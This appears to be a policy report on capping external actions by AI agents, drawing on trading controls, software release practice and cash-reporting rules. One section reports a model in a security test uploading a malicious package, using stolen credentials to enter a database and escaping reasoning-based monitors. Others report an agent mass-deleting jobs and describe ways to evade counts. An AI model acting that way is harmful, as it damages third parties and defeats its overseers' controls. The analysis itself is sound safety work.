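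AI Village later adopted a stricter rule, which requires agents to submit the recipient and text of any message to a new person for approval. The organisers approve it only if it offers that person substantial value. Replies don't need approval. The organisers adopted the rule because agents often overestimated how much people would welcome their messages, or didn't consider whether people would welcome them. The rule still relies on agents using the approval tool, because they could send messages through their browsers without it.

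Reading every message is feasible for a project with about 15 agents, but it would be expensive for a large fleet. At one minute each, 20,000 emails a day would occupy about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. As the exemption for replies suggests, a developer could reduce this cost by setting a separate, low limit on first emails to strangers and allowing more replies and emails to existing customers. An operator's mail server could usually identify first emails by checking whether the recipient had written before. With a limit of 100 first emails a day, two people could read them all in under an hour.

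## What have limits on automated trading shown?

On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had no automatic limit that could stop the program. European rules now require trading firms to have several such limits, and exchanges restrict how fast each member can send orders. These rules are probably the closest existing model for limits on AI agents, but they rely on exchanges knowing who sent every order. Charging firms for excessive orders, instead of blocking the orders, has had mixed results.

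### Knight Capital's missing checks

In 2011 and 2012, Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To fill an order for 1,000 shares, for example, it might buy 100 shares ten times. It had to count the shares it had already bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, traced the fault to a counter that Knight had moved (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 it installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that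 had once switched on the old function. When orders with that setting reached the missed server on August 1, the old function began sending orders without a working counter to stop it.

The fault turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million completed trades, about 19,000 for each order and almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The average trade was for about 100 shares and lost roughly $115. A limit on the number of actions suits this kind of harm, because no single trade did much damage.

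Knight lacked two checks that could have stopped the router early. It didn't compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Another part of its system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but didn't send that information to the router.

Knight also had no automatic stop tied to its total exposure. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit didn't block further orders. If the positions built up evenly over the 45 minutes, the account passed $2 million in about one second.

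Knight relied on people to notice problems. Its monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Before the opening, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which spread the fault to those servers too. An automatic stop would have avoided this mistake, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault first.

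A simple cap on the number of orders might have worked less well than either missing check. The router normally accounted for at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, so the cap would have needed to be high enough to allow a busy day's orders. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have revealed the problem almost immediately.

Operators of AI agents could use the same comparison. If a shop asks its agents to email 212 customers about a late delivery, its mail server can block the 213th email, even if the shop is still thousands of emails below its daily limit. This works only when the task sets the number in advance, and a request to "find new customers" doesn't set one.

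Knight was already subject to a rule that should have prevented the loss. Since July 2011, the SEC had required brokers to block duplicate orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied, but it had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. An auditor of an action budget should therefore check that a counter exists and also test the budget by making a fleet of agents misbehave in a safe environment.

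### European limits on messages and repeated trades

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use trading algorithms to check orders before sending them. The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU. Some checks concern the price or size of an order, and others count the firm's actions.

Firms must limit the number of messages they send. A message can submit, change or cancel an order, so an order that never leads to a trade still counts. Counting messages is stricter than counting completed trades, and it doesn't require waiting to find out which orders succeeded.

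Firms must also include every order in their calculations immediately. A firm that recorded its orders only afterwards, as some gateways for AI models record usage, would have trouble complying.

The regulation also requires a throttle on repeated trading. The firm counts how many times an algorithm has applied a strategy. After a set number, the system switches itself off until a designated staff member switches it back on.

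An action budget with a sliding window doesn't need anyone to reset it. If a faulty agent sends 20,000 unwanted emails on Monday, it can send another 20,000 on Tuesday as the first ones drop out of the count. A throttle like the one in the regulation would keep the agent off until somebody restarted it. The two would work well together, because the budget would limit the total and the throttle would make sure that someone investigates unusual activity.

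A firm can still send an order that its controls have blocked, but only as a temporary exception for a specific trade. Risk management staff must check the exception and a designated person must authorise it. This lets urgent orders go ahead without raising the limit for other orders.

However, the regulation doesn't set a maximum number of messages or repetitions. Each firm chooses its own limits, so a careless firm could set them too high to be useful.

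### What the regulator said in 2026

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed these controls in 2024, after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that most firms had the controls, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing isn't binding. It gives no figures on how many errors the controls have stopped, so it is more useful as a guide to where such limits go wrong.

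Some of ESMA's advice would address a failure like Knight's. When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, ESMA expects the firm to check the running total against the original order, not just each small order separately. This is partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. The equivalent for agents would be to check all the emails a task produces together, including those sent by any helpers the agent starts.

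ESMA also distinguishes between hard and soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and traders can't override it by themselves or avoid it by splitting the order. Changing the limit should involve the firm's risk management and compliance staff. A soft block comes earlier and warns the trader, who can continue after taking a deliberate step, such as re-entering the order. ESMA requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. With a budget of 20,000 emails, a developer might warn operators at 15,000 and stop their agents at 20,000.

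Firms can omit the throttle if their strategies don't involve preset repetition or if another control serves the same purpose, provided they justify this in their annual self-assessment. The exception is reasonable, but it means some firms have no control that requires a human reset.

The throttle also depends on what counts as one strategy. According to ESMA, the rules don't define this in detail, and a firm might claim to have thousands of strategies. If each had its own count, the firm could repeat much the same trade many times before any strategy reached its limit. A developer would face a similar problem if it limited each "task" without defining what counts as a task.

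Some firms let clients send orders directly to an exchange through the firm's systems. ESMA says such a firm must apply its own controls to these orders, separate from any that the clients use, and must keep sole authority over the settings. A developer whose model runs agents for other businesses could similarly set a limit that those businesses can't change, while letting them set lower ones for themselves.

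In the briefing, ESMA also notes that some firms use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which simpler algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human involved. It tells firms to consider the risks of those signals when they design their controls. It doesn't propose a separate limit for AI, so the same message limit applies whether the idea for the trade came from a person or a model.

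ESMA expects firms to record how often each control is triggered. An action budget should have the same record, because a limit that never blocks anything may be too high, and one that blocks something every hour may be interrupting ordinary work.

### Limits on orders per second

Exchanges have their own limits, so they don't depend entirely on their members' controls. *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires trading venues to limit the number of orders each member sends per second. Venues must also be able to suspend a member and cancel its outstanding orders.

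A limit per second mainly protects the exchange's computers from sudden bursts. A limit of 100 orders a second still allows 2.88 million orders in an eight-hour day. Like a per-agent limit, it also doesn't cap the combined total, which can grow as more members join. But an exchange decides whom to admit, and a firm can't create a thousand new members overnight the way an operator can create agents.

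The power to cancel outstanding orders would also be useful for agents. It works because an order can wait on the exchange before anyone accepts it. Most emails are sent immediately, but an operator could hold its agents' emails for ten minutes. If the agents suddenly began sending thousands, the operator could cancel those still being held.

Exchanges must publish their policies on these limits, but not the exact number of orders allowed per second. Keeping the number private makes it harder for traders to deliberately stay just below the limit. Keeping a daily action budget secret would probably do more harm than good, because operators need to plan their work.

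### India's threshold for retail investors

India counts orders to decide which retail investors must register their own trading programs. Finsec Law Advisors, an Indian law firm, explains that investors must register a program with an exchange only if it sends more than 10 orders per second on that exchange. But NSE (2025), the National Stock Exchange of India, says that all orders clients send through a broker's programming interface count as algorithmic and must carry a tag, even below that threshold.

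The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the national regulator, announced the rules in February 2025. It planned to start them that August but delayed them to October after brokers and software companies asked for more time. According to Business Standard, the full framework was due to apply to all brokers from April 1, 2026.

A program that sent 10 orders a second throughout the six-and-a-quarter-hour main trading session would place 225,000 orders a day without having to register, so the threshold cannot replace a limit on the total. The tags may be more useful to anyone designing an action budget, because they let an exchange measure automated orders from small investors before deciding whether to restrict them. Developers could similarly label all external actions by agents and ask for more information only from operators whose agents act unusually fast.

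### Charges for too many orders

Some exchanges charge members that send many orders for each trade they complete. If a firm submits, changes and cancels orders 500 times and completes five trades, its order-to-trade ratio is 100. Sending so many orders puts a load on the exchange's computers, and a high ratio can be a sign that a firm is manipulating the market by placing orders it never intends to trade on.

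Frequent changes to offers can also be a sign of useful work. Market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell a share, update their offers whenever the price moves. A charge that discourages them could make trading more expensive for everyone.

Three studies tested what happened when exchanges introduced such charges. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from other European countries, from two months before Italy's charge to two months after. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) compared shares in Norway that had attracted high order-to-trade ratios with shares that hadn't. India twice introduced charges on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?* (Aggarwal, Panchapagesan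 and Thomas) compared futures on individual shares with similar shares that had no futures, using 39 matched pairs for the first charge and 41 for the second.

In the table, the spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, depth is the amount on offer, and price impact is how far trades move the price.

| Charge | Which orders counted | Change in orders per trade | Change in trading conditions |
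|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, April 2012 | All | From 30–200 to 10 or fewer | Spread unchanged, depth at the best prices down about 20%, price impact up about 45% |
| Norway, September 2012 | Mainly those cancelled or made less attractive within one second | No significant change for the most affected shares | No significant change |
| India, October 2009 | All derivatives orders | Down 4.2, from about 26 | Spread down about 30%, depth up 14–15% |
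| India, July 2012 | Algorithmic derivatives orders more than 1% from the last price, except market makers' | No significant change | Spread narrower, most other measures unchanged |

#### Did message traffic fall?

Italy had the largest drop, even though the charge was small. Firms paid one to two and a half euro cents for each order above 100 per trade, up to a maximum of €1,000 a day. An earlier study by the Italian regulator found only seven of about 90 firms exceeded 100 orders per trade on an average day, and one averaged 1,947. The exchange collected almost nothing from the charge. Friederich and Payne suspect the firms changed their behaviour because they feared stricter rules. If so, a developer shouldn't expect a fee of a few cents per email to have the same effect without the prospect of stricter rules from a regulator.

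Useful activity may also have fallen less than the ratio did. Friederich and Payne counted changes to the five best buying and selling offers and found a smaller decline, so many of the missing orders may have been further from the market price.

The evidence from Norway is weaker. Jørgensen and colleagues found that traders who had placed more than 50 orders per trade in a given share in May 2012 had reduced that ratio by an average of 36% by September. But there were only 64 such cases, and unusually high ratios tend to fall anyway. Ratios that had been below 50 rose by an average of 54%. The exchange told the researchers that nobody had yet paid the charge, which suggests that traders adapted to it or that the exemptions covered most of what they did.

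#### Did trading become more expensive?

The same kind of charge made trading harder in Italy and easier in India in 2009, although both applied to all orders. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that India's charge removed unproductive orders that clogged the exchange and exposed other traders to losses. In Italy, the firms that cut back were probably supplying much of the market's depth. Jørgensen and colleagues also cite a Canadian study by Malinova, Park and Riordan, which found that spreads rose 9% because fast market makers withdrew after the regulator began basing its fees on messages as well as trades.

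The effect therefore seems to depend on who sends the extra orders and why. So an AI developer has reason to find out which operators' agents take the most actions before limiting them, since the busiest might be spammers or a hospital group sending test results.

None of these studies is conclusive. They cover only a few months around each charge, and the Indian comparison leaves out most of the heavily traded shares because the researchers couldn't find close matches for them.

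The studies also disagree about whether activity moves elsewhere. In India, the order-to-trade ratio for the underlying shares, which the 2009 charge didn't cover, rose by about a quarter relative to the comparison group. In Italy, Friederich and Payne found that depth fell even across all the main electronic exchanges combined, so traders hadn't simply moved their orders to a rival exchange.

#### What did the exemptions do?

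Norway exempted orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, and changes that offered a better price or a larger quantity. Jørgensen and colleagues think this is why trading conditions didn't worsen. That's plausible, because market makers could qualify for the exemption by doing what the exchange wanted.

India's 2012 exemptions mostly changed the prices at which traders placed orders. The share of futures orders more than 1% from the last price fell by 13 percentage points compared with the control group, but the total number of orders per trade didn't fall. Traders could avoid the charge by moving an order inside the exempt band. If an action budget exempted replies to customers, operators would similarly have a reason to send other messages as replies.

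In February 2026, SEBI widened one of India's exemptions to cover orders for share options priced within 40% or 20 rupees of the last traded price, whichever is greater. The previous limit was 0.75%, according to a circular from MSEI, another Indian exchange. For an option that last traded at 10 rupees, the new exemption covers every price up to 30 rupees, so the charge can now have little effect on cheap options.

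A ratio also doesn't limit the total number of orders. With a threshold of 100, a firm that completes ten trades can send 1,000 orders without paying, and one that completes 1,000 trades can send 100,000. Norway ignored trades worth less than 500 kroner when calculating the ratio, which stopped firms from using tiny trades to increase their allowance.

A ratio might still help identify unwanted emails. Hardly any of the strangers the AI Village agents emailed sent a grateful reply, so a limit on the number of first emails per reply received could have caught the problem sooner than a daily limit. Such a ratio wouldn't suit appointment reminders, which most people have no reason to answer.

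### What carries over to AI agents

Requiring a human reset would also work well for small fleets of AI agents. Suppose an operator's agents have to stop after every 1,000 emails until an employee has spent ten minutes checking a sample. At 20,000 emails a day, the checks would take a little over three hours. At a million a day, they would occupy about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, so a large operator would need to reserve the checks for unusual activity. The person who resets the agents also shouldn't be the one who wants the emails sent, for the same reason that ESMA doesn't let traders override hard blocks.

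Exchanges have a single point of entry, which most external actions by AI agents lack. An order can reach an exchange only through a member or someone using a member's access, and the exchange can refuse it. An agent that wants to contact a customer might use email, a text message, a web form or a social network, and thousands of separate companies run the servers that receive its emails. Card networks come closer to a single point of entry for payments.

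Knight's case suggests a partial answer. Knight sent orders to several trading venues, so the best place to add them all up was its own router, just before they left. For an operator of AI agents, the equivalent is its own mail server, provided the operator blocks the agents' other routes out.

Markets also identify their members, which is harder to do with AI models. Regulators could fine Knight because they knew which orders it had sent, whereas an ordinary email doesn't show which model wrote it.

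Trading controls can also use more information. An order includes the share, price and quantity, so software can limit the value at risk as well as the number of orders. An email contains no comparable information about how much harm it could do.

The rules also treat each trading firm separately. If 500 firms bought the same faulty algorithm, ESMA would hold each of them responsible for its own copy, but nothing in these rules would limit the total number of orders from all 500, as an action budget for a whole model would have to. The nearest equivalent is the requirement that exchanges be able to manage sharp price swings, for example by pausing trade in a share. A pause responds to the combined effect of everyone's orders, even if every firm is within its own limits. But it relies on a public price that reveals the problem within seconds, and email has no such signal.

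## Does it make sense to limit the number of software releases?

A limit on the number of releases is a poor way to prevent harm from software, because one release can reach a single machine or millions. Practices that engineers already use work better. Staged release limits how many machines get a change before someone has checked it, and an error budget stops new releases after too much downtime. It makes more sense to limit the number of code submissions, because agents now submit code faster than people can review it.

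### From a change to a machine

A programmer or agent saves a change to a program as a commit, then "pushes" one or more commits to a site that hosts code, such as GitHub. They may then open a pull request, which asks a project's maintainers to accept the changes. If the maintainers agree, they merge the changes into the main version of the code. Later they publish a release, which may combine hundreds of changes, and other people's machines install it.

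Each step gives a different count. The table uses GitHub's totals for the year to September 30, 2026, from EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

| Step | What it counts | GitHub's total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Saved changes | 34.3 billion |
| Push | Uploads of one or more commits | 17.9 billion |
| Merged pull request | Proposals that a project accepted | 1.3 billion |
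| Release | Versions that users can install | not given |
| Installation | Machines that run a version | not given |

GitHub recorded about 26 commits for every merged pull request, though many commits never go through a pull request. Faulty software does most of its damage after it is installed, and GitHub can't track what happens then.

Even a single step can be hard to count. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, and EconoTimes gives 7.38 billion for September. If traffic grew throughout the year, those figures allow at most about 28.8 billion commits in total, well short of 34.3 billion, so GitHub was probably using more than one definition of a commit.

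### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches its customers' computers for attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent Windows machines a file meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the file made them crash. Microsoft estimated that this one update disabled about 8.5 million machines. In its first review, CrowdStrike (2024) described the update as part of "regular operations".

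Counting releases would not have distinguished the CrowdStrike update that caused the July 2024 outage from the company's harmless ones. According to the technology news site The Stack, CrowdStrike had sent out three similar updates by April without trouble. On July 19 it sent two more, one of them faulty. A limit of two a day would have allowed both, and a limit of one would have prevented the outage only if the harmless update had gone first.

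CrowdStrike checked these files with a program called the Content Validator, but a bug in the validator let the faulty one through. The company ran automated tests on new versions of its main software, then released them to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose which of their machines got the latest version. It did not roll out the smaller updates gradually.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by July 29, ten days after the outage began. The company then improved its tests and, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), added more deployment layers and acceptance checks. The Stack explains that CrowdStrike now sends an update to a small test group first, then to successively larger groups if it works, and withdraws it if problems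 appear. CrowdStrike didn't propose sending fewer updates, which could have made its customers slower to detect new attacks.

### Staged release

Suppose a company sends an update to 1% of its customers' machines, checks them, sends it to 10%, checks again, and then sends it to everyone. With 8.5 million machines, the first stage would reach 85,000 and the second would bring the total to 850,000. A fault that crashed machines immediately would probably show up in the first stage, before the update reached the other 99%.

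Rarer faults are harder to catch. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, about 85 of the 85,000 will crash, which the company should notice. But a company with only 10,000 machines to update would have 100 in a 1% first stage, and a 90% chance of seeing no crashes (0.999¹⁰⁰). It would need about 3,000 machines in that stage for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, so small publishers should start with more than 1%.

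A one-day wait between stages is too short to reveal a fault that appears after a week, or malicious code designed to stay inactive until then. But waiting also delays security fixes. If each of the first two stages lasts a day, 90% of machines stay exposed for two extra days.

Staging also limits each release separately, so it has the same weakness as a per-agent limit. If 200 agents each released a different change to a random 1% of the same machines on the same day, the chance that a particular machine would get none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. About 87% of the machines would be running at least one unchecked change, even though every agent had followed the staging rule.

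One solution is to send every new change to the same 1% of machines. That protects the rest, but engineers may struggle to work out which of 200 changes caused a crash. Another is to give all the agents a shared budget for exposure, such as unchecked changes on at most 5% of machines at any time. An agent would reserve 1% of machines before a release and return them once the change passed its first check. If each check took an hour, the agents could test up to 120 changes a day. This would be a kind of action budget, but it would limit the share of machines at risk instead of the number of releases.

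A limit that counts every stage of a release could discourage operators from releasing software gradually, since an update released in three stages would use three times as much of the limit as one released to everyone at once. It is better to count each change once. Fixing a bad release often requires another release, so any hard limit should also keep a reserve for repairs and withdrawals.

### Error budgets

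Google's error budget limits how much failure a service can have before its engineers must stop releasing new features. The engineers agree on a target, such as having the service work 99.9% of the time over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so this target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. A target of 99.99% would allow 4.32 minutes.

While some of the allowance remains, the team can release as often as it likes. If one outage lasts 30 minutes, 13.2 minutes are left. A second outage of 15 minutes uses up the rest, and the team stops releasing anything except urgent repairs until the first outage is more than 30 days old.

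An error budget has a clear advantage over a fixed limit on the number of releases. A team that releases 50 times a day without trouble can carry on, while one that releases once a month and causes an hour's outage each time has to stop and find out why. An operator could give all its agents one shared error budget, so that a bad release by one agent pauses the others as well. This would delay some good work, but it seems reasonable because agents that run on the same model may repeat the same mistake.

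An error budget can't prevent the first failure, no matter how large that failure is. One day of downtime is 1,440 minutes, about 33 times what a 99.9% uptime target allows in a month. CrowdStrike's update would have gone out as planned, and an error budget would only have delayed the next one. Staging can contain the first mistake and an error budget makes a second less likely, so it is best to use both.

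Error budgets also miss harm that causes no downtime, such as stolen passwords. And an AI developer couldn't easily keep one for a whole model, because it doesn't see most outages in its customers' services.

### How much code agents submit

In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests on GitHub, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub regards its count as a minimum because it includes only the agents it can detect. Undetected agents may have written some of the other pull requests, which these figures imply rose from roughly 90 million to as many as 165 million.

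Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a separate tracker, found an agent's mark on 21% of the public pull requests it sampled, in data up to October 31. This share may be lower than GitHub's partly because GitHub's figures generally include private projects. The tracker also found a mark from Claude on 19.8% of public pull requests that day. Outsiders can rarely estimate how many external actions one developer's models take. They can here because the agents label their work, but the estimate misses any pull request whose label has been removed.

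Releases seem to have grown much more slowly than pull requests. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (rushter, 2026) found that the number of new package versions published each week on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, had risen 30% since 2025. The post attributes the rise to AI but doesn't test other explanations. Even so, the slower growth suggests that a limit on pull requests would affect agents' work much sooner than a limit on releases.

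Large numbers of changes can do harm even if each one is harmless. Campbell reports that GitHub blamed an outage in August on "capacity failures" caused by record traffic. Reviewers are also under pressure, and they may have more to check in each pull request from an agent. Rojas reports that 87% of agents' pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. Limiting the number of changes makes sense for this kind of harm, since every extra request takes up computing capacity or someone's time.

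### New limits on code and packages

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting projects limit how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. Drafts don't count, and projects can exempt trusted contributors. Since August, organisations have been able to set the limit for all their projects at once, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

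Limiting open requests instead of the total is sensible because it ties contributors' pace to the time reviewers have. If the limit is three and reviews take a week, a contributor gets about three reviewed a week. But a contributor can close a request and open another, so the limit is weaker against a program that submits requests regardless of whether anyone accepts them.

Schmalbach points out in *GitHub Is Capping the AI Pull Request Flood* that agents' pull requests count towards a project's limit on how many each account can have open, but that GitHub has no site-wide limit on AI code. With a limit of three per project, one account could keep 3,000 requests open across 1,000 projects. In a discussion under GitHub's *Maintainer Month Update*, one user complained about accounts that report 45 problems in 43 projects in a day, and asked for a "High Activity" label on such accounts instead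 of more caps. GitHub wrote that it was exploring a limit across all projects. If that limit applied to each account, it still wouldn't cap the total from one AI model.

Sonatype chose monthly limits for each organisation that publishes on Maven Central, the public library of Java software it runs. Sonatype's *Maven Central publishing limits* reports that 10% of namespaces, the names under which software is published, accounted for over 70% of new releases in 90 days. A limit on the heaviest users can therefore cover most releases without affecting most publishers. Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits* lists agents, commercial platforms and other automated systems among the sources of demand.

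Like Microsoft with its email limits, Sonatype began by issuing notices without blocking anything. Sonatype's *Request for Comments* explains that it moved enforcement to October 1, 2026 after feedback from publishers. From that date, Sonatype (2026) requires publishers above the free limits to have a paid subscription, unless they have an exemption or a higher limit. It also requires a subscription for any software that supports a commercial product, even if the organisation publishes very little. The rules are closer to a charge for heavy or commercial use than to a cap on releases.

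The choice of unit was also a problem for Sonatype's limits. In a chat with Fox, who works on Maven Central, a developer who uses the Kotlin programming language explained that a single Kotlin release can include separate files for about 15 platforms. A typical Java library needs only one file for each part, so the developer estimated that the limits were ten times stricter for Kotlin. A limit on files restricts storage better than a limit on releases, but it penalises software that supports many platforms.

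Some limits apply inside the companies that build AI. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes a cleanup agent at Anthropic that deleted about 200 computing jobs in 90 seconds, affecting about 20 engineers, after an error removed the filter specifying which jobs to delete. Another team then limited deletions to a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource in each section of the system. People can override the limit in exceptional cases, but the override doesn't work in an agent's session.

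Malhotra estimates that such a limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. The estimate is an engineer's judgment rather than a test result, but it's plausible because the damage grew with every deletion. Like a per-agent limit, though, the limit doesn't cap the total across all sections.

For new features, Malhotra describes a form of staged release. An agent can switch a feature on for test systems and the company's own staff, watch for bugs and switch it off. It can't release the feature to customers without a key held by someone else. This seems more useful than a limit on the number of features, because the agent can test any number of them before anyone outside the company is at risk.

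### One malicious package

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The test's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it. The model used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

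The model published three versions of one package, which would count as one action if the limit counted packages and three if it counted releases. Either number would look normal for a coding agent, and a limit low enough to block these releases would also block ordinary work.

The number of machines doesn't reliably indicate the harm here either. CrowdStrike's update reached more than 500,000 times as many machines as this package, but it didn't give an intruder access to a company's data. Knight Capital's faulty release initially caused damage from a single server.

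Neither staged release nor an error budget would have been a reliable defence. One of the 15 systems belonged to the security company and installed new packages to check them for malware, so the test itself exposed that system. An error budget responds to downtime, and a password can be stolen without causing any.

The appropriate limit for this test was zero external actions, because Anthropic had intended the model to have no internet access. A gateway that blocked every upload to a public software library would have stopped the package without judging whether it was malicious. But the gateway would have had to cover every connection, including one that nobody knew was open.

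A fixed block also has an advantage over a safeguard that relies on the model's account of what it is doing. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed this incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its separate live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did reliably catch the behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Better models therefore reduce the need for a block but don't yet remove it.

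Outside tests, a limit of zero releases would stop agents from publishing software even when operators want them to. An operator could instead let agents update its own packages on an approved list as often as needed, and set the limit at zero for new packages unless a person approves an exception. A new package like the one Mythos 5 uploaded would then have to wait for approval.

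## How do people and models get round a count?

People get round a count in five common ways: they split one large action into small ones, pack many actions into one, relabel an action as a kind that doesn't count, move it to a channel that nobody counts, or act under several identities. Each has a usual countermeasure, which also burdens people who aren't trying to evade the count. No published study appears to have tested whether AI agents would choose to evade an action budget, but recent experiments show that some models often cheat on other tasks and that agents copy cheating from one another.

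| Pattern | Example with agents | Limit it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Ten payments of $9,000 instead of one of $90,000 | A limit on large actions |
| Packing | One email to 500 people instead of 500 emails | A limit on the number of actions |
| Relabelling | An advertisement sent as a reply to a customer | A limit that exempts some kinds of action |
| Changing channel | A message through a web form instead of the email tool | A limit on one tool or service |
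| Multiplying identities | One company registered as 20 operators | A limit on each account |

Splitting a large payment into smaller ones gets round a limit on the number of large payments. Suppose an operator's agents may make 100 payments a day, of which only five may exceed $10,000. Ten payments of $9,000 use up ten of the 100 and none of the five. A plain count of all payments discourages splitting but rewards packing, which means merging many payments into one. A limit on the total value covers both, which is another reason to limit the number and the value of payments together.

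### Splitting cash deposits

US banks must report a customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Some people avoid being reported by making several smaller transactions, which is called structuring. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the US government audit office GAO, notes that the Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and had never adjusted it for inflation.

Banks therefore have to add related transactions together. The federal rule, eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to include all its US branches in the total. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 into their employer's account. If the bank knows the same person made both deposits, it has to report $11,000.

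A money transfer company asked FinCEN about a customer who had handed cash to two of its agents on the same day, including $7,000 to the second. The company knew about both transactions, but neither agent knew about the other's. The rule depends on what the institution knows, so the company has to add the transactions together. Like those agents, an AI instance may not know what other instances have done.

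Adding up transactions works only if a bank can tell which ones belong together, so in 1986 Congress also made it a crime to split them deliberately to avoid reporting. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It rises to ten if the offender breaks another law at the same time, or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

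Prosecutors have to prove why someone made small transactions. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a Nevada casino. He learned that banks report large cash transactions, then bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew the splitting was illegal, not only that he wanted to avoid the reports. The Justice Department wrote that the decision "truly upset" its prosecutions, because investigators had generally not collected that kind of evidence. Congress removed the requirement later in 1994, but prosecutors still have to show that the person meant to avoid a report.

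These countermeasures take a lot of work. Financial institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million reports from the ten years to 2023 in FinCEN's own portal. Some banks also told GAO that the rules for adding up transactions were unclear, and some investigators said that large combined reports on unrelated people were no use to them.

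If the reporting threshold had risen with prices, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO estimates that banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. The threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026), though a Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise it to $30,000. The reports do have some value: tax investigators searched them about a million times in fiscal year 2025, according to the IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026). A developer that asks operators to report every large batch of actions should still expect to read few of the reports, and should revise the threshold as ordinary use grows.

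The criminal law also affected many people who had earned their money legally. TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax service, examined 278 structuring investigations in which it could identify the money's source, and found that the source was legal in 91% of them. The tax service had been seizing such money without filing criminal charges, and many owners gave up trying to get it back. TIGTA also reports that in October 2014 the tax service stopped pursuing seizures of legally earned money in structuring cases.

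A shop that takes in and deposits $9,000 a day looks much like a customer who splits up a larger deposit. An operator whose agents pay ten invoices of $9,000 to one supplier could also have an ordinary reason. It therefore seems better to add up payments to the same supplier automatically and hold anything over the limit for approval than to punish operators for a suspicious pattern.

### Packing more into each unit

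In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and could have up to 710 on submarines. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 on land and could have up to 950 at sea. The agreement did not limit warheads, and one missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target.

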